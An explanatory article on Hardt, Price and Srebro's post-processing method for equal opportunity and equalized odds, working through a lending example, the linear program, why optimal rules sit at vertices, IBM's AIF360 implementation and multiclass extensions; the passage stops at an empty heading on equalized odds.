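# Hardt, Price and Srebro's post-processing method for equal opportunity

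## What does equal opportunity require, and what does the method start from?

In machine learning, equal opportunity is a fairness requirement for systems that make yes/no decisions about people. Of the people who merit a yes, the same share in every group must get one. If a bank lends to nine in ten of the men who would repay, it must also lend to nine in ten of the women who would repay. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) defined the requirement mathematically in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* and gave a method for meeting it. The method starts from a finished classifier, a program that already makes such decisions, and changes some of its decisions without retraining it.

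Moritz Hardt was then a research scientist at Google Brain, Eric Price was at the University of Texas at Austin, and Nathan Srebro was at the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago. Lenders, employers and courts had begun to use machine learning in areas where the law forbids discrimination. A White House working group had warned in 2014 that the way engineers build and use big-data systems could cause discrimination by accident, and a later White House report called for "equal opportunity by design" in fields such as credit scoring. Hardt, Price and Srebro thought engineers still had no vetted procedure to follow. In *Equality of Opportunity in Machine Learning*, a blog post announcing their paper, Hardt (2016) gave the example of a lender that has little data on a group whose members differ from everyone else in ways that bear on repayment. The lender's predictions for that group will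 probably be worse, and it may mark too many members as high risks even though they pay their loans back.

Researchers in educational testing had already worked with similar criteria in the 1960s and 1970s, according to *Classification*, a textbook chapter that Hardt co-wrote.

### The terms, and a running example

A supervised learning algorithm uses past cases with recorded outcomes to produce a rule for predicting the outcomes of new cases. The outcome is the target, Y. Here Y is either 0 or 1, and 1 is the favourable value, such as repaying a loan. "Qualified" means only that a person has Y = 1. The protected attribute, A, is a person's group, for instance race or sex, and X is everything else on file about the person. The original prediction, Ŷ, is the existing classifier's yes (1) or no (0).

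Many models first produce a score R, such as a credit score, that is higher for people more likely to be qualified. A lender turns the score into a decision by picking a threshold and accepting everyone above it. The lender makes many loans that go bad if the threshold is low, and turns away many people who would have repaid if it is high.

Two rates describe how a classifier treats a group. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of qualified people it accepts, P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = a), where the bar means "given that". The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of unqualified people it accepts, P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, A = a). In the credit industry, analysts who predict default often call default the "positive" class, which swaps false positives and false negatives.

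The two kinds of error are rarely equally bad. A loss function, ℓ(ŷ, y), specifies how bad it is to predict ŷ when the truth is y. In *Attacking discrimination with smarter machine learning*, an interactive companion to the paper, Wattenberg, Viégas and Hardt assume that a repaid loan earns the bank $300 and a default costs it $700, so wrongly refusing an applicant costs the bank $300 in lost profit and wrongly accepting one costs it $700. The simplest loss function assigns 1 to an error of either kind, which makes the expected loss equal to the error rate.

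All of this assumes that the decision itself does not change the outcome. *Classification* gives the example of a school that predicts which students will drop out and then helps them, which makes its predictions wrong. Harsh loan terms could similarly affect whether a borrower repays.

Suppose a lender has used a classifier to approve or reject 1,500 applicants from two groups, and knows whether each would have repaid a loan.

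| | Group 0 | Group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified people | 600 | 200 |
| Qualified and accepted | 540 | 120 |
| Unqualified people | 400 | 300 |
| Unqualified and accepted | 80 | 30 |
| True positive rate | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| False positive rate | 0.2 | 0.1 |

In group 0 the classifier refuses 60 qualified people and accepts 80 unqualified ones. In group 1 it refuses 80 qualified people and accepts 30 unqualified ones. That makes 250 errors, one for every six applicants. If refusing a qualified person cost the lender $300 and accepting an unqualified one cost $700, these errors would cost $119,000.

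### Two remedies that the authors rejected

Hardt and colleagues dismissed removing group membership from the training data as an ineffective remedy, because other features can together reveal the group. These features are called redundant encodings. In an example from *Classification*, visits to the website Pinterest were slightly more common among American women than men. One such hint says little about any one person, but a browsing history contains many, and together they can identify a person's sex with fair accuracy. Researchers have also predicted sex from photographs of the retina. If group membership helped the original model, a model trained without it will tend to recover the same information from the remaining features and learn essentially the same function.

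Ignoring group membership can also cause harm. In *Fairness Through Awareness*, Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011) imagined a minority whose most talented students go into science and engineering, while the majority's go into finance. An employer who wants talent but doesn't know about this difference recruits economists from both groups and misses the minority's most talented people. Wattenberg and colleagues simulated loan applicants from two groups that were equally likely to repay but whose scores had different spreads. When the bank applied the single most profitable threshold to everyone, one group received fewer loans, and its creditworthy members were less likely to get one than those in the other group.

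A second remedy is demographic parity, the requirement that the lender accept the same share of each group whatever their outcomes:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1).

The running example is far from demographic parity. The classifier accepts 620 of the 1,000 people in group 0 (62%) and 150 of the 500 in group 1 (30%). Hardt and colleagues raised two objections to making these rates equal, drawing on the earlier paper by Dwork and colleagues.

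One problem is that parity doesn't constrain who gets accepted within each group. To match 62%, the lender must accept 310 people from group 1, and it could satisfy parity exactly by choosing all 300 of the unqualified and 10 of the qualified. Dwork and colleagues pointed out that a firm could deliberately choose unsuitable members of a minority, then use their poor record as a reason to stop choosing any. They also mentioned a milder version that apparently occurs in hiring, where firms under audit interview enough minority candidates but take less care to invite the strongest. Even a lender acting in good faith will choose badly from group 1 if it has little data on that group.

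The other objection is that parity rules out a perfect predictor. In group 0, 60% of people are qualified, compared with 40% in group 1. A classifier that never made a mistake would accept exactly those shares, violating parity. Hardt's blog post gives the example of heart failure, which is substantially more common in men than in women. A doctor would not want a model to predict it equally often for both.

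This second objection assumes that Y is the right measure of who deserves a yes, so someone who thinks the recorded outcomes themselves reflect past injustice has little reason to accept it. *Classification* notes that some defenders of parity start from the view that all groups have an equal claim to acceptance. Parity has also stayed in use despite the objections. Benítez-Peña, Kolic and colleagues (2026), in *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning*, still describe independence from the group, for which demographic parity is the standard formulation, as the most widely adopted group criterion. This may be partly because parity is often the easiest criterion to handle mathematically.

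### Equalized odds and equal opportunity

Hardt and colleagues kept the comparison between groups but compared qualified people with qualified people and unqualified people with unqualified people. Equalized odds is the requirement that both rates match:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = 1), for y = 1 and for y = 0.

The equation requires the two groups to have equal true positive rates when y = 1 and equal false positive rates when y = 0. Equivalently, Ŷ is independent of A given Y. The lender may still accept a larger share of one group than of the other, but only to the extent that a larger share of that group is qualified.

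Equal opportunity keeps just the half of this that concerns qualified people:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = 1).

Equal opportunity requires that people who would repay a loan have the same chance of getting one in either group. It doesn't constrain the chances of people who would default. Hardt, Price and Srebro justify this relaxation by noting that Y = 1 often stands for an advantage, such as a promotion or a college place, and that one may want to rule out discrimination only among people with that outcome. A weaker requirement also allows more decision rules, so the best of them typically has a lower expected loss.

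The lender in the example violates equal opportunity because its true positive rate is 0.9 in group 0 and 0.6 in group 1. This means it refuses 10% of qualified people in group 0 and 40% in group 1. To raise group 1's true positive rate to 0.9, the lender would have to accept 180 of the 200 qualified people in that group, 60 more than it does now. It also violates equalized odds, because its false positive rate is 0.2 in group 0 and 0.1 in group 1.

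A perfect predictor has a true positive rate of 1 and a false positive rate of 0 in every group, so it satisfies both equalized odds and equal opportunity, and the second objection to parity applies to neither. The objection about careless selection still applies to equal opportunity, but not to equalized odds, because a lender that accepted a larger share of the unqualified from one group would violate the condition on false positives. Under equal opportunity, the lender could keep its present decisions in group 0 and accept nine in ten applicants from group 1 by lottery. It would accept 180 of the 200 qualified applicants in group 1 and 270 of the 300 unqualified ones, and the true positive rates would match at 0.9. The method always pairs the fairness condition with a loss function to account for the cost of those 270 bad loans. Equalized odds needs a loss function too, since a lender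 that refuses everybody also satisfies it.

Hardt, Price and Srebro also argued that their criteria improve incentives. Under an ordinary classifier, people whose outcomes the model predicts badly suffer undeserved refusals. Under either of the new criteria, they argued, the burden of poor prediction shifts to the decision maker, who can reduce it by collecting better data and building a better model. This argument plausibly describes a lender's incentives, but it isn't evidence that lenders respond to them, and the paper's case study could not provide any because it works from existing credit scores.

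### Correcting the decisions, not the model

An engineer can intervene at three points to meet a criterion of this kind. Pre-processing changes the data before training, for example by reweighting the records or transforming the features so that they no longer reveal the group. In-processing changes the training, usually by adding a fairness term or a constraint to the objective the algorithm minimises. Post-processing changes the model's decisions without altering the data or the model. It is the least common of the three in research. A 2024 review by Hort and colleagues, as reported by Benítez-Peña and colleagues, listed 123 publications on pre-processing, 212 on in-processing and 56 on post-processing.

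Hardt and colleagues chose post-processing for practical reasons. Training pipelines are complicated, and a fairness constraint complicates them further. The people responsible for a decision often have no access to the pipeline because they bought the score from someone else. Intervening during training can give the most accurate result, as *Classification* acknowledges, but it requires the raw data and control over training, and a technique built for one type of model may not work for another. A correction applied afterwards works on any classifier. The common complaint is that it uses group membership explicitly, treating two people with the same score differently because they belong to different groups.

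The paper calls the corrected rule a derived predictor, written Ỹ. By Definition 4.1, a predictor is derived from a score R and the protected attribute A if it is a possibly randomised function of R and A alone. Equivalently, Ỹ is independent of the features X given R and A. The same definition covers a yes/no prediction, with Ŷ in place of R. A randomised rule may involve a coin toss, so two people in the same group with the same prediction can receive different answers.

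This is a severe restriction. The classifier in the example refused 350 people in group 1, of whom 80 are qualified and 270 are not. A derived predictor cannot pick out the 80, because it uses only each person's group and original prediction, which are the same for all 350. It can only set a single probability of acceptance for all of them. With two groups and two possible predictions, there are four combinations of group and prediction, so four probabilities describe the whole rule. Each probability, written p_ŷa, is the chance that a person in group a with original prediction ŷ is accepted.

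Choosing those numbers takes more information than applying them. To fit the rule, the lender needs data on people whose outcome, group and original prediction are all known, because it cannot compute a true positive rate without outcomes. To apply the rule to a new applicant, whose outcome is not yet known, it needs only the group and the original prediction. The applicant's other features are used only to make that original prediction.

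The method can be fitted from eight counts: the numbers of qualified applicants accepted and refused, and of unqualified applicants accepted and refused, in each of the two groups. In the example, these are 540, 60, 80 and 320 for group 0 and 120, 80, 30 and 270 for group 1. Hardt and colleagues assumed that a lender can estimate these proportions very accurately from a sample, provided that neither the groups nor the outcomes are too lopsided, and they ignored sampling error. Their criteria are "oblivious", meaning that they depend only on the joint distribution of target, group and prediction. Given the eight counts and a loss function, the lender can find the best four probabilities by solving a small linear program, which minimises a linear function under linear equalities and inequalities.

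## How does a linear program correct a yes/no prediction?

The unknowns in the program are the four acceptance probabilities, p_ŷa. For example, p_10 is the chance of a yes for someone in group 0 whom the classifier accepted, and p_01 is the chance of a yes for someone in group 1 whom it refused. A lender that keeps every decision unchanged sets p_10 and p_11 to 1, and p_00 and p_01 to 0.

Linear programming applies only if the fairness condition and the expected loss are both linear in these unknowns, meaning that each unknown is multiplied only by a fixed number.

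### How the new rates depend on the four probabilities

The classifier accepted a share TPR_a of the qualified people in group a and refused the remaining 1 − TPR_a. The derived predictor accepts people who had an original yes with probability p_1a, and people who had an original no with probability p_0a. Its true positive rate in group a is therefore

new TPR_a = TPR_a·p_1a + (1 − TPR_a)·p_0a.

The same reasoning for unqualified people gives

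new FPR_a = FPR_a·p_1a + (1 − FPR_a)·p_0a.

Suppose the lender keeps every original yes in group 1 and also accepts a random half of the people the classifier refused, so p_11 = 1 and p_01 = 0.5. The true positive rate rises from 0.6 to 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8, while the false positive rate rises from 0.1 to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55. Because the classifier was right about most of the people it refused, this adds about 40 qualified applicants and 135 unqualified ones.

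Both formulas use the same p_0a for qualified and unqualified people. Tang and Zhang (2022), in *Attainability and Optimality*, derive them from the condition that the new decision is independent of Y given the group and the original prediction. The lender's coin toss meets this condition because it depends only on the applicant's group and original prediction. A rule built on the underlying score can violate it, because the score usually contains more information about Y than the yes/no prediction does.

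### The reachable rates fill a parallelogram

Each group's pair of rates is a point on a plane, with the false positive rate on the horizontal axis and the true positive rate on the vertical. Without randomness, the lender can apply only four rules to a group's predictions, and each rule gives one point.

| Rule for the group | p_1a | p_0a | Group 0 (FPR, TPR) | Group 1 (FPR, TPR) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
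| Refuse everyone | 0 | 0 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Keep the original decisions | 1 | 0 | (0.2, 0.9) | (0.1, 0.6) |
| Reverse the original decisions | 0 | 1 | (0.8, 0.1) | (0.9, 0.4) |
| Accept everyone | 1 | 1 | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |

Reversing the decisions reflects the original point through (0.5, 0.5). These four points are the corners of a parallelogram, and the lender can reach any point inside it or on its edges by randomising. Lemma 4.3 in the paper by Hardt and colleagues gives this region as the convex hull of the four points, the smallest convex shape that contains them.

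The lemma as worded is slightly too strong. It states that a predictor is derived if and only if its rates lie in the parallelogram for each group, but a predictor that uses other features could also have such rates. The proof shows that some derived predictor achieves a given pair of rates exactly when the pair lies in the parallelogram, which is enough for the method to work.

The area of the parallelogram is the absolute difference between the original true and false positive rates, which is 0.7 for group 0 and 0.5 for group 1. Group 1's parallelogram is thinner because the classifier separates qualified from unqualified people less well in that group. If the two rates were equal, the parallelogram would collapse onto the diagonal from (0, 0) to (1, 1), and every derived rule would accept qualified and unqualified people equally often. When the rates differ, each point in the parallelogram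 corresponds to exactly one pair of acceptance probabilities, which the lender can find by solving the two rate formulas.

Equal opportunity requires the two groups' points to be at the same height, which is the true positive rate. Each parallelogram spans every height from 0 to 1, so the lender can choose any true positive rate for one group and match it in the other. Equalized odds requires both groups to be at the same point, which must lie where the parallelograms overlap. Group 0 can't stay at (0.2, 0.9) under equalized odds, because in group 1 a false positive rate of 0.2 allows a true positive rate of at most about 0.64.

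The overlap always includes the diagonal, so equalized odds can always be achieved, even if only by ignoring the classifier and assigning predictions by lottery. If the classifier does better than chance in both groups, the overlap also includes points above the diagonal. However, Tang and Zhang point out that the resulting performance is at best equal to the classifier's performance in its weakest group, and often worse.

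### The expected loss and the complete program

The lender can calculate the expected loss separately for each combination of group and original prediction. Suppose a combination contains q qualified and u unqualified people, and the lender accepts each with probability p. On average, it will wrongly refuse q(1 − p) people and wrongly accept u·p, for a total of q + (u − q)·p errors.

| Group and original decision | Qualified | Unqualified | Expected errors |
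|---|---|---|---|
| Group 0, accepted | 540 | 80 | 540 − 460·p_10 |
| Group 0, refused | 60 | 320 | 60 + 260·p_00 |
| Group 1, accepted | 120 | 30 | 120 − 90·p_11 |
| Group 1, refused | 80 | 270 | 80 + 190·p_01 |

Adding the last column gives the function to minimise, and the formula for the true positive rate gives the constraint. The program for equal opportunity is:

minimise 800 − 460·p_10 + 260·p_00 − 90·p_11 + 190·p_01

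subject to 0.9·p_10 + 0.1·p_00 = 0.6·p_11 + 0.4·p_01,

with all four probabilities between 0 and 1.

The constant 800 is the number of errors the lender would make by refusing everyone, since 800 applicants are qualified. Keeping the original decisions gives 800 − 460 − 90 = 250 errors, as before, but breaks the constraint.

Many rules satisfy the constraint. The lottery described earlier, which accepts nine in ten applicants from group 1 and leaves group 0's predictions unchanged, makes 430 errors on average. Another rule leaves group 1's predictions unchanged and randomly withdraws a third of the acceptances in group 0. It lowers group 0's true positive rate to 0.6 and makes about 403 errors. A standard solver finds the best rule, which makes fewer errors than either of these, without trying every rule.

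For equalized odds, the lender adds a second constraint, for the false positive rates:

0.2·p_10 + 0.8·p_00 = 0.1·p_11 + 0.9·p_01.

The lottery fails this one, with 0.2 on the left and 0.9 on the right.

Unequal costs change the objective and leave the constraints alone. With the costs assumed earlier, $300 for a wrong refusal and $700 for a wrong acceptance, the expected cost in dollars is

240,000 − 106,000·p_10 + 206,000·p_00 − 15,000·p_11 + 165,000·p_01.

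Accepting people the classifier refused is now much less attractive, relative to keeping its acceptances, than when both errors counted the same.

Proposition 4.4 in the paper states that the best derived predictor under equalized odds solves a linear program in four variables, with all coefficients determined by the joint distribution of prediction, group and outcome. The proposition is correct, but its printed proof contains a mistake. Hardt and colleagues split the cases by whether the new decision agrees with the original one, then replace P(Ỹ = y′, Y = y | Ỹ = Ŷ) with P(Ŷ = y′, Y = y). This step is valid only if agreement is independent of the pair (Ŷ, Y), the original prediction and the outcome, but a derived predictor usually changes some predictions more often than others.

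On average, the lottery changes 315 of the 350 refusals in group 1, 15 of the 150 acceptances there, and nothing in group 0. These 330 changes affect 22% of all applicants. The lottery leaves an average of 430 errors, but the printed formula gives 470, the number that would result from reversing 22% of the lender's 250 wrong decisions and 22% of its 1,250 right ones.

A programmer who used the printed formula to minimise errors would in effect minimise the number of changed decisions, even though some changes add more errors than others. Reversing an acceptance in group 0 adds 0.74 errors on average, while reversing a refusal in group 1 adds 0.54. Awasthi, Kleindessner and Morgenstern (2019), in *Equalized odds postprocessing under imperfect group information*, write the program correctly, with a separate coefficient for each combination of prediction and group. They also note that the best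 solution may not be unique. If exactly half of all people are qualified, adding the same amount to all four probabilities in an optimal solution leaves the error rate unchanged, so the result is also optimal as long as the probabilities stay between 0 and 1.

### A widely used implementation

AI Fairness 360 (AIF360), an open-source toolkit that IBM released in 2018, includes a version of the method. The file that implements it, IBM's *eq_odds_postprocessing.py* (2018), adapts earlier code by Geoff Pleiss. A user supplies one dataset with the true outcomes and another with the classifier's predictions. The code calculates each group's error rates and passes a linear program with four unknowns to a general-purpose solver.

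The program differs from the one above in two ways. The code always imposes both equalized odds constraints, with no option for equal opportunity alone. Its objective is also the new false positive rate minus the new true positive rate, added up over the two groups. For the lender in the example, that is

−0.7·p_10 + 0.7·p_00 − 0.5·p_11 + 0.5·p_01.

These coefficients don't depend on the size of the groups or the share of qualified people, and the user can't set how much each type of error counts. Since the constraints give both groups the same rates, the code in effect maximises the common true positive rate minus the common false positive rate. That is equivalent to minimising the error rate only when half of all applicants are qualified.

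The simplification is harmless for this lender because, under equalized odds, the code's objective, the error count and the dollar costs all lead to the same rule. It would matter if only one in ten applicants in each group were qualified and the classifier's rates stayed the same. The code would return the same rule, which would then be wrong about 16% of applicants. Refusing everyone would also satisfy equalized odds and would be wrong about only 10%. A lender might still prefer the code's rule, since refusing everyone means making no loans, but it should make that choice by setting the costs.

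Awasthi and colleagues describe the method as a separate toss of a biased coin for each new person. IBM's function instead takes a whole batch, shuffles the people in each combination of group and prediction, and changes the predictions for a fixed share of them, rounded down. With p_01 = 0.5 and 350 refused applicants in group 1, it accepts exactly 175, whereas separate coin tosses would give a number that varies around 175. For a large batch this is an advantage, because it removes some of the chance variation.

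The rounding disables the correction for a batch of one, because any fraction below 1 rounds down to zero. A refused applicant processed alone gets a yes only if p_0a is exactly 1, and an accepted applicant gets a no only if p_1a is exactly 0. A lender that ran the function on each application as it arrived could therefore see almost none of the effect of a correctly fitted rule.

The newest release on piwheels' *aif360* page is 0.6.1, from April 2024, and the package tracker DepScope still listed it as the latest version in May 2026. Ecosyste.ms' *aif360* page recorded two commits in a year but about 21,600 downloads in a month, so the toolkit remains in use despite slow development. Users who want equal opportunity itself can choose a different package, error-parity. Its documentation, socialfoundations' *Constraints*, lists equal true positive rates as an option, with a tolerance for how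 far the groups may differ.

### More than two possible outcomes

Many predictions have more than two possible values. A college, for instance, may admit an applicant normally, with a scholarship or to an honours programme. Putzel and Lee (2022), in *Blackbox Postprocessing for Multiclass Fairness*, extended the program to any number of classes and groups. In place of two probabilities per group, they use a matrix Pᵃ, whose entry in row i and column k is the chance that a person in group a receives class i when the classifier predicted class k. A second matrix, Zᵃ, describes the original classifier. Its entry in row k and column j is the share of people in group a with true class j for whom the classifier predicted k. The new classification rates are then the matrix product

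Wᵃ = PᵃZᵃ, or entry by entry, Wᵃ_ij = Σ_k Pᵃ_ik·Zᵃ_kj.

With two classes, the entry for qualified people who receive a yes is the formula for the new true positive rate given above. The data determine Zᵃ, so the new rates are still linear in the unknowns. The underlying independence assumption holds for any classifier, provided that the new decision uses only the group and the original prediction. Putzel and Lee suggest that it fails when the original classifier is very weak, but a weak classifier makes the corrected predictions less useful without invalidating the algebra.

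The fairness criteria can be generalised to several classes in more than one way. Equal opportunity then requires that, for each true class, the same share of people in every group receive the correct label. The strictest version of equalized odds requires the whole matrix Wᵃ, and so the rate of each specific mistake, to be the same in every group. Putzel and Lee give the example of predicting how soon someone will reoffend. Predicting three years when the truth is one year is a much worse mistake than predicting three when the truth is two, so equal overall error rates could hide an important difference. They also define an intermediate version that equalises the rate of correct labels and the overall rate of false detections for each class.

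Like the lender in the two-class case, a user of this version has to randomise, because always choosing the most probable class would undo the correction. If people with a given original prediction should keep it with probability 0.6, a user who always chooses the more probable class keeps it every time, and may end up with exactly the original predictions.

The choice of loss also matters more with several classes. In 936 runs on synthetic data, Putzel and Lee compared a plain count of errors with a loss that gives rare combinations of group and class the same weight as common ones. With the plain count, 30% of runs produced rules that never predicted at least one of the classes, compared with 0.2% with the weighted loss. However, the weighted loss gave lower overall accuracy.

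A linear program can also enforce fairness criteria that aren't based on error rates. In *Happiness as a Measure of Fairness*, Pichler, Romanelli and Piantanida (2025) let the user define a numerical benefit for each person, which may depend on features such as the size of the loan, and require the average benefit to be about equal in two groups. The problem remains a linear program because the average benefit for each combination of group, original prediction and new decision is a fixed number that the user can estimate from data. In their synthetic example, the two groups had the same chance of approval, but one asked for $50,000 more per loan. The equalized odds rule left a gap of $25,384 in average funding. Their program closed the gap and lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point.

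Other researchers have applied linear programs to richer outputs than a single predicted class. Xian and Zhao (2024) adjust a model's scores for several classes, and their method can use a prediction of each person's group when the actual group isn't available. *Group Fairness Meets the Black Box* (2025) applies this approach to closed language models, which users can't retrain. On BiasBios, a dataset of biographies labelled by occupation, the experiments equalised only the true positive rates for each occupation, because most of the unfairness was in those rates and full equalized odds would have taken more computation.

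More classes require more data, since the number of entries in the matrices grows with the square of the number of classes. With two groups, three classes need 18 entries and five classes need 50. Putzel and Lee tested the strictest version of equalized odds on four real datasets. When they fitted and evaluated the rule on the same people, the disparity between groups fell to zero in all four datasets, and accuracy fell by at most 7% of its original value. They then fitted the rule on 80% of the people and tested it on the remaining 20%, rotating the split so that everyone was in a test set once.

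| Dataset | People | Classes | Accuracy before → after | Disparity before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bar exam results | 22,406 | 3 | 88% → 83% | 0.11 → 0.01 |
| Parkinson's severity | 5,875 | 3 | 93% → 82% | 0.04 → 0.05 |
| Cannabis use | 1,885 | 3 | 74% → 61% | 0.07 → 0.16 |
| Obesity level | 1,490 | 5 | 78% → 41% | 0.05 → 0.07 |

The correction made the classifier fairer on new people only in the largest of the four datasets. In the other three, it reduced accuracy and increased the disparity it was meant to remove. Putzel and Lee attribute this mainly to sampling error, which Hardt, Price and Srebro had excluded by assuming that the joint distribution was known.

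## Why does the optimum lie at a vertex, and what follows from that?

Under equal opportunity, the lender's best rule keeps every original decision in group 0 and every acceptance in group 1. It also accepts a random three quarters of the people in group 1 whom the classifier refused. This rule makes 392.5 errors on average, compared with 250 for the original classifier and 430 for the lottery that accepts nine in ten people from group 1. Three of the rule's four acceptance probabilities are 0 or 1, so the lender randomizes only for the people in group 1 whom the classifier refused.

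Other lenders' programs have similarly simple solutions. A linear function on a polytope always reaches its minimum at a vertex, and at a vertex of this program most of the probabilities are 0 or 1. But a small change in the data can make a distant vertex the best one, which abruptly changes the lender's decisions.

### Two kinds of polytope

A polytope is a bounded region defined by linear constraints, and a vertex is one of its corners. Hardt and colleagues use "polytope" for the parallelograms in the plane of error rates.

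The linear program searches a different space, in which each point gives all four acceptance probabilities. Each probability lies between 0 and 1, so this space is a four-dimensional cube. The equal opportunity constraint is a single linear equation. The points that satisfy it form a three-dimensional slice of the cube, called the feasible set, which contains every rule that meets the constraint. Equalized odds adds a second equation, which reduces the feasible set to a polygon.

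At a vertex of the feasible set, neither group has to be at a corner of its parallelogram. A group is at a corner if both its probabilities are 0 or 1, on an edge if one is fractional, and in the interior if both are. The lender's best rule puts group 0 at a corner, (0.2, 0.9), and group 1 on an edge, at (0.775, 0.9).

One can also optimise in the plane of error rates. In *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics*, Jiang and Dobriban (2025) first find the best pair of rates for each group and then construct a rule that achieves them. Using the acceptance probabilities makes it easier to show how much randomness a rule needs.

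### Why some vertex is always optimal

*LP Formulation and Geometry*, a textbook chapter, gives two definitions of a corner and proves them equivalent. Geometrically, a corner is a point of the region that doesn't lie between two other points of the region. Algebraically, it is a feasible point where as many linearly independent constraints are active as there are unknowns. A constraint is active if it holds with equality, and constraints are linearly independent if no constraint's coefficients are a linear combination of the others'.

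The proof starts from any optimal point x. Such a point exists because the feasible set is closed, bounded and nonempty (refusing everyone satisfies the fairness constraint). If x is a vertex, the proof is complete.

If x is not a vertex, fewer than n independent constraints are active there, so there is a direction d such that moving along either d or −d keeps them all active. The other constraints have slack at x, so a short enough step in either direction stays in the feasible set.

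The loss is linear, so it changes at a constant rate along d. If that rate were negative, a step along d would reduce the loss, and if it were positive, a step along −d would. Either would contradict the assumption that x is optimal, so the rate is zero and every feasible point on the line through x in direction d is also optimal.

Because the feasible set is bounded, continuing along d eventually brings the point to a constraint that was not active before. This constraint is independent of those already active, because moving along d changes its value but not theirs. The new point is still optimal and has at least one more independent active constraint. After at most n such moves, n independent constraints are active, so the point is an optimal vertex.

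Lecture notes from the University of Cambridge give essentially this proof for programs in which every variable is at least zero. Some condition on the region's shape is necessary. Brown University's *APMA 1210 Lecture 5* (2022) gives the example of the region between two parallel lines, which has no corners. MIT's *Week 2 Lecture Notes* show that it is enough for the region to contain no infinite line, and a set of probabilities between 0 and 1 can't contain one.

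The proof also covers ties. If two neighbouring vertices have the same minimal loss, every point on the edge between them is optimal too. Some solvers return a point from the middle of the edge, which gives a rule with more randomness than necessary. The lender can remove the extra randomness by choosing either vertex instead, without changing the expected loss.

Ties are rarer than the example by Awasthi and colleagues suggests. In that example, half of all people are qualified, and adding the same amount to all four probabilities gives another optimal rule. Under equalized odds, this shift is possible only if the classifier's true and false positive rates are equal in at least one group, which makes its predictions there worthless. Otherwise, the optimal rule already has one probability at 0 and another at 1, so there is no room to shift all four.

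### How many probabilities can be fractional?

The program has four unknowns, so four independent constraints must be active at a vertex. Under equal opportunity, the fairness equation is always one of them. The other three must be bounds that fix a probability at 0 or 1. A probability can't be both, so the three bounds apply to three different probabilities. At least three of the four probabilities are therefore 0 or 1, and the lender randomises in at most one cell (a combination of group and original prediction).

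Equalized odds has two fairness equations. At least two probabilities are then 0 or 1, and the lender randomises in at most two cells.

With k groups there are 2k probabilities. Equal opportunity takes k − 1 equations, because each of the other groups only has to match the first. An optimal vertex therefore has at most k − 1 fractional probabilities. Equalized odds takes twice as many equations, so up to 2(k − 1) probabilities can be fractional. *Auditing and Achieving Intersectional Fairness in Classification Problems* (2019) sets up a similar program with two probabilities for every group. A lender that defined its groups by combining two sexes with five ethnicities would have ten groups and 20 probabilities. At most nine would be fractional under equal opportunity, and at most 18 under equalized odds.

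Without the one fractional probability, the lender in the example would have to accept a much worse rule. The possible true positive rates would be 0, 0.1, 0.9 and 1 in group 0, and 0, 0.4, 0.6 and 1 in group 1. They match only at 0 and 1, so the lender would have to refuse everyone, making 800 errors, or accept everyone, making 700. *On the Power of Randomization in Fair Classification and Representation* (2024) has a similar example for demographic parity, in which the only deterministic rules that satisfy parity are the constant ones. Those are wrong half the time, while a randomised rule is wrong three eighths of the time. In a binary example from Tang and Zhang, a randomised classifier came much closer to equalized odds than a deterministic one of similar accuracy.

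Randomness also creates a practical problem, because the same applicant can get different answers if the lender runs the program twice. Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, tested ThresholdOptimizer, a tool in the open-source toolkit Fairlearn that applies a related correction to scores. Identical runs gave different outputs even though Narla had fixed the random seed of every underlying classifier, because the tool makes its own random draws. The results became reproducible only when Narla also passed a seed to each of the 22 calls to the tool. A lender that wants to reconstruct a decision later needs to record the draw.

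### Solving the example for equal opportunity

The program has only four unknowns, so it can be solved by hand. Once the common true positive rate t is fixed, the lender can look separately in each group for the way to reach t with the lowest expected loss.

A lender that starts by refusing everyone can raise a group's true positive rate by accepting people from either of the group's two cells. For each cell, the table shows the change in the number of errors per unit increase in the true positive rate.

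| Cell from which the lender accepts people | Change in errors per unit of t | Most the cell can add to t |
|---|---|---|
| Group 0, originally accepted | −460 / 0.9 ≈ −511 | 0.9 |
| Group 0, originally refused | 260 / 0.1 = 2,600 | 0.1 |
| Group 1, originally accepted | −90 / 0.6 = −150 | 0.6 |
| Group 1, originally refused | 190 / 0.4 = 475 | 0.4 |

In both groups, it is cheaper to begin with the people the classifier accepted. Group 0 runs out of them at t = 0.9 and group 1 at t = 0.6. Adding the two groups' costs gives the smallest possible number of errors for each t:

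E(t) = 800 − 661.1·t for t up to 0.6,

E(t) = 425 − 36.1·t for t from 0.6 to 0.9,

E(t) = 3,075·t − 2,375 for t from 0.9 to 1.

The graph of E has three straight pieces. It is convex, meaning that its slope never decreases, because the lender first uses the cells that add the fewest net errors per unit of t. Errors fall steeply until t = 0.6, fall slightly to their minimum at t = 0.9, and then rise very steeply.

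| t | p_10 | p_00 | p_11 | p_01 | Expected errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 800 |
| 0.6 | 2/3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 403.3 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.75 | 392.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 700 |

All four rows are vertices of the feasible set. The set has six other vertices, but each makes more errors than the most accurate rule with the same true positive rate.

To raise group 1's true positive rate to 0.9, the lender accepts 60 more qualified people and, on average, 202.5 more unqualified people. The false positive rate in group 1 rises from 10% to 77.5%, while in group 0 it stays at 20%.

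The acceptances in group 1 therefore become much less informative. Originally, 80% of the people the lender accepted in that group would have repaid. Under the corrected rule, fewer than 44% would, barely more than the 40% who would repay if the lender accepted the whole group.

*Fairness Theatre* (2026) reports a similar trade-off in real student data. It tests several ways of correcting the predictions of software that predicts which students are on track, after those predictions are made. One correction, which is not Hardt and colleagues' method, changed 86 predictions when applied to age, mostly for students of unknown age, the smallest group. That group's true positive rate rose from 0.937 to 0.975, and its false positive rate rose from 0.371 to 0.665. Because more of these students were predicted to be on track, fewer appeared on advisers' caseloads. When a classifier already finds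 most of the qualified people in a group, few qualified people remain among those it rejects, so a small gain in the true positive rate can add many false positives.

### Solving the example for equalized odds

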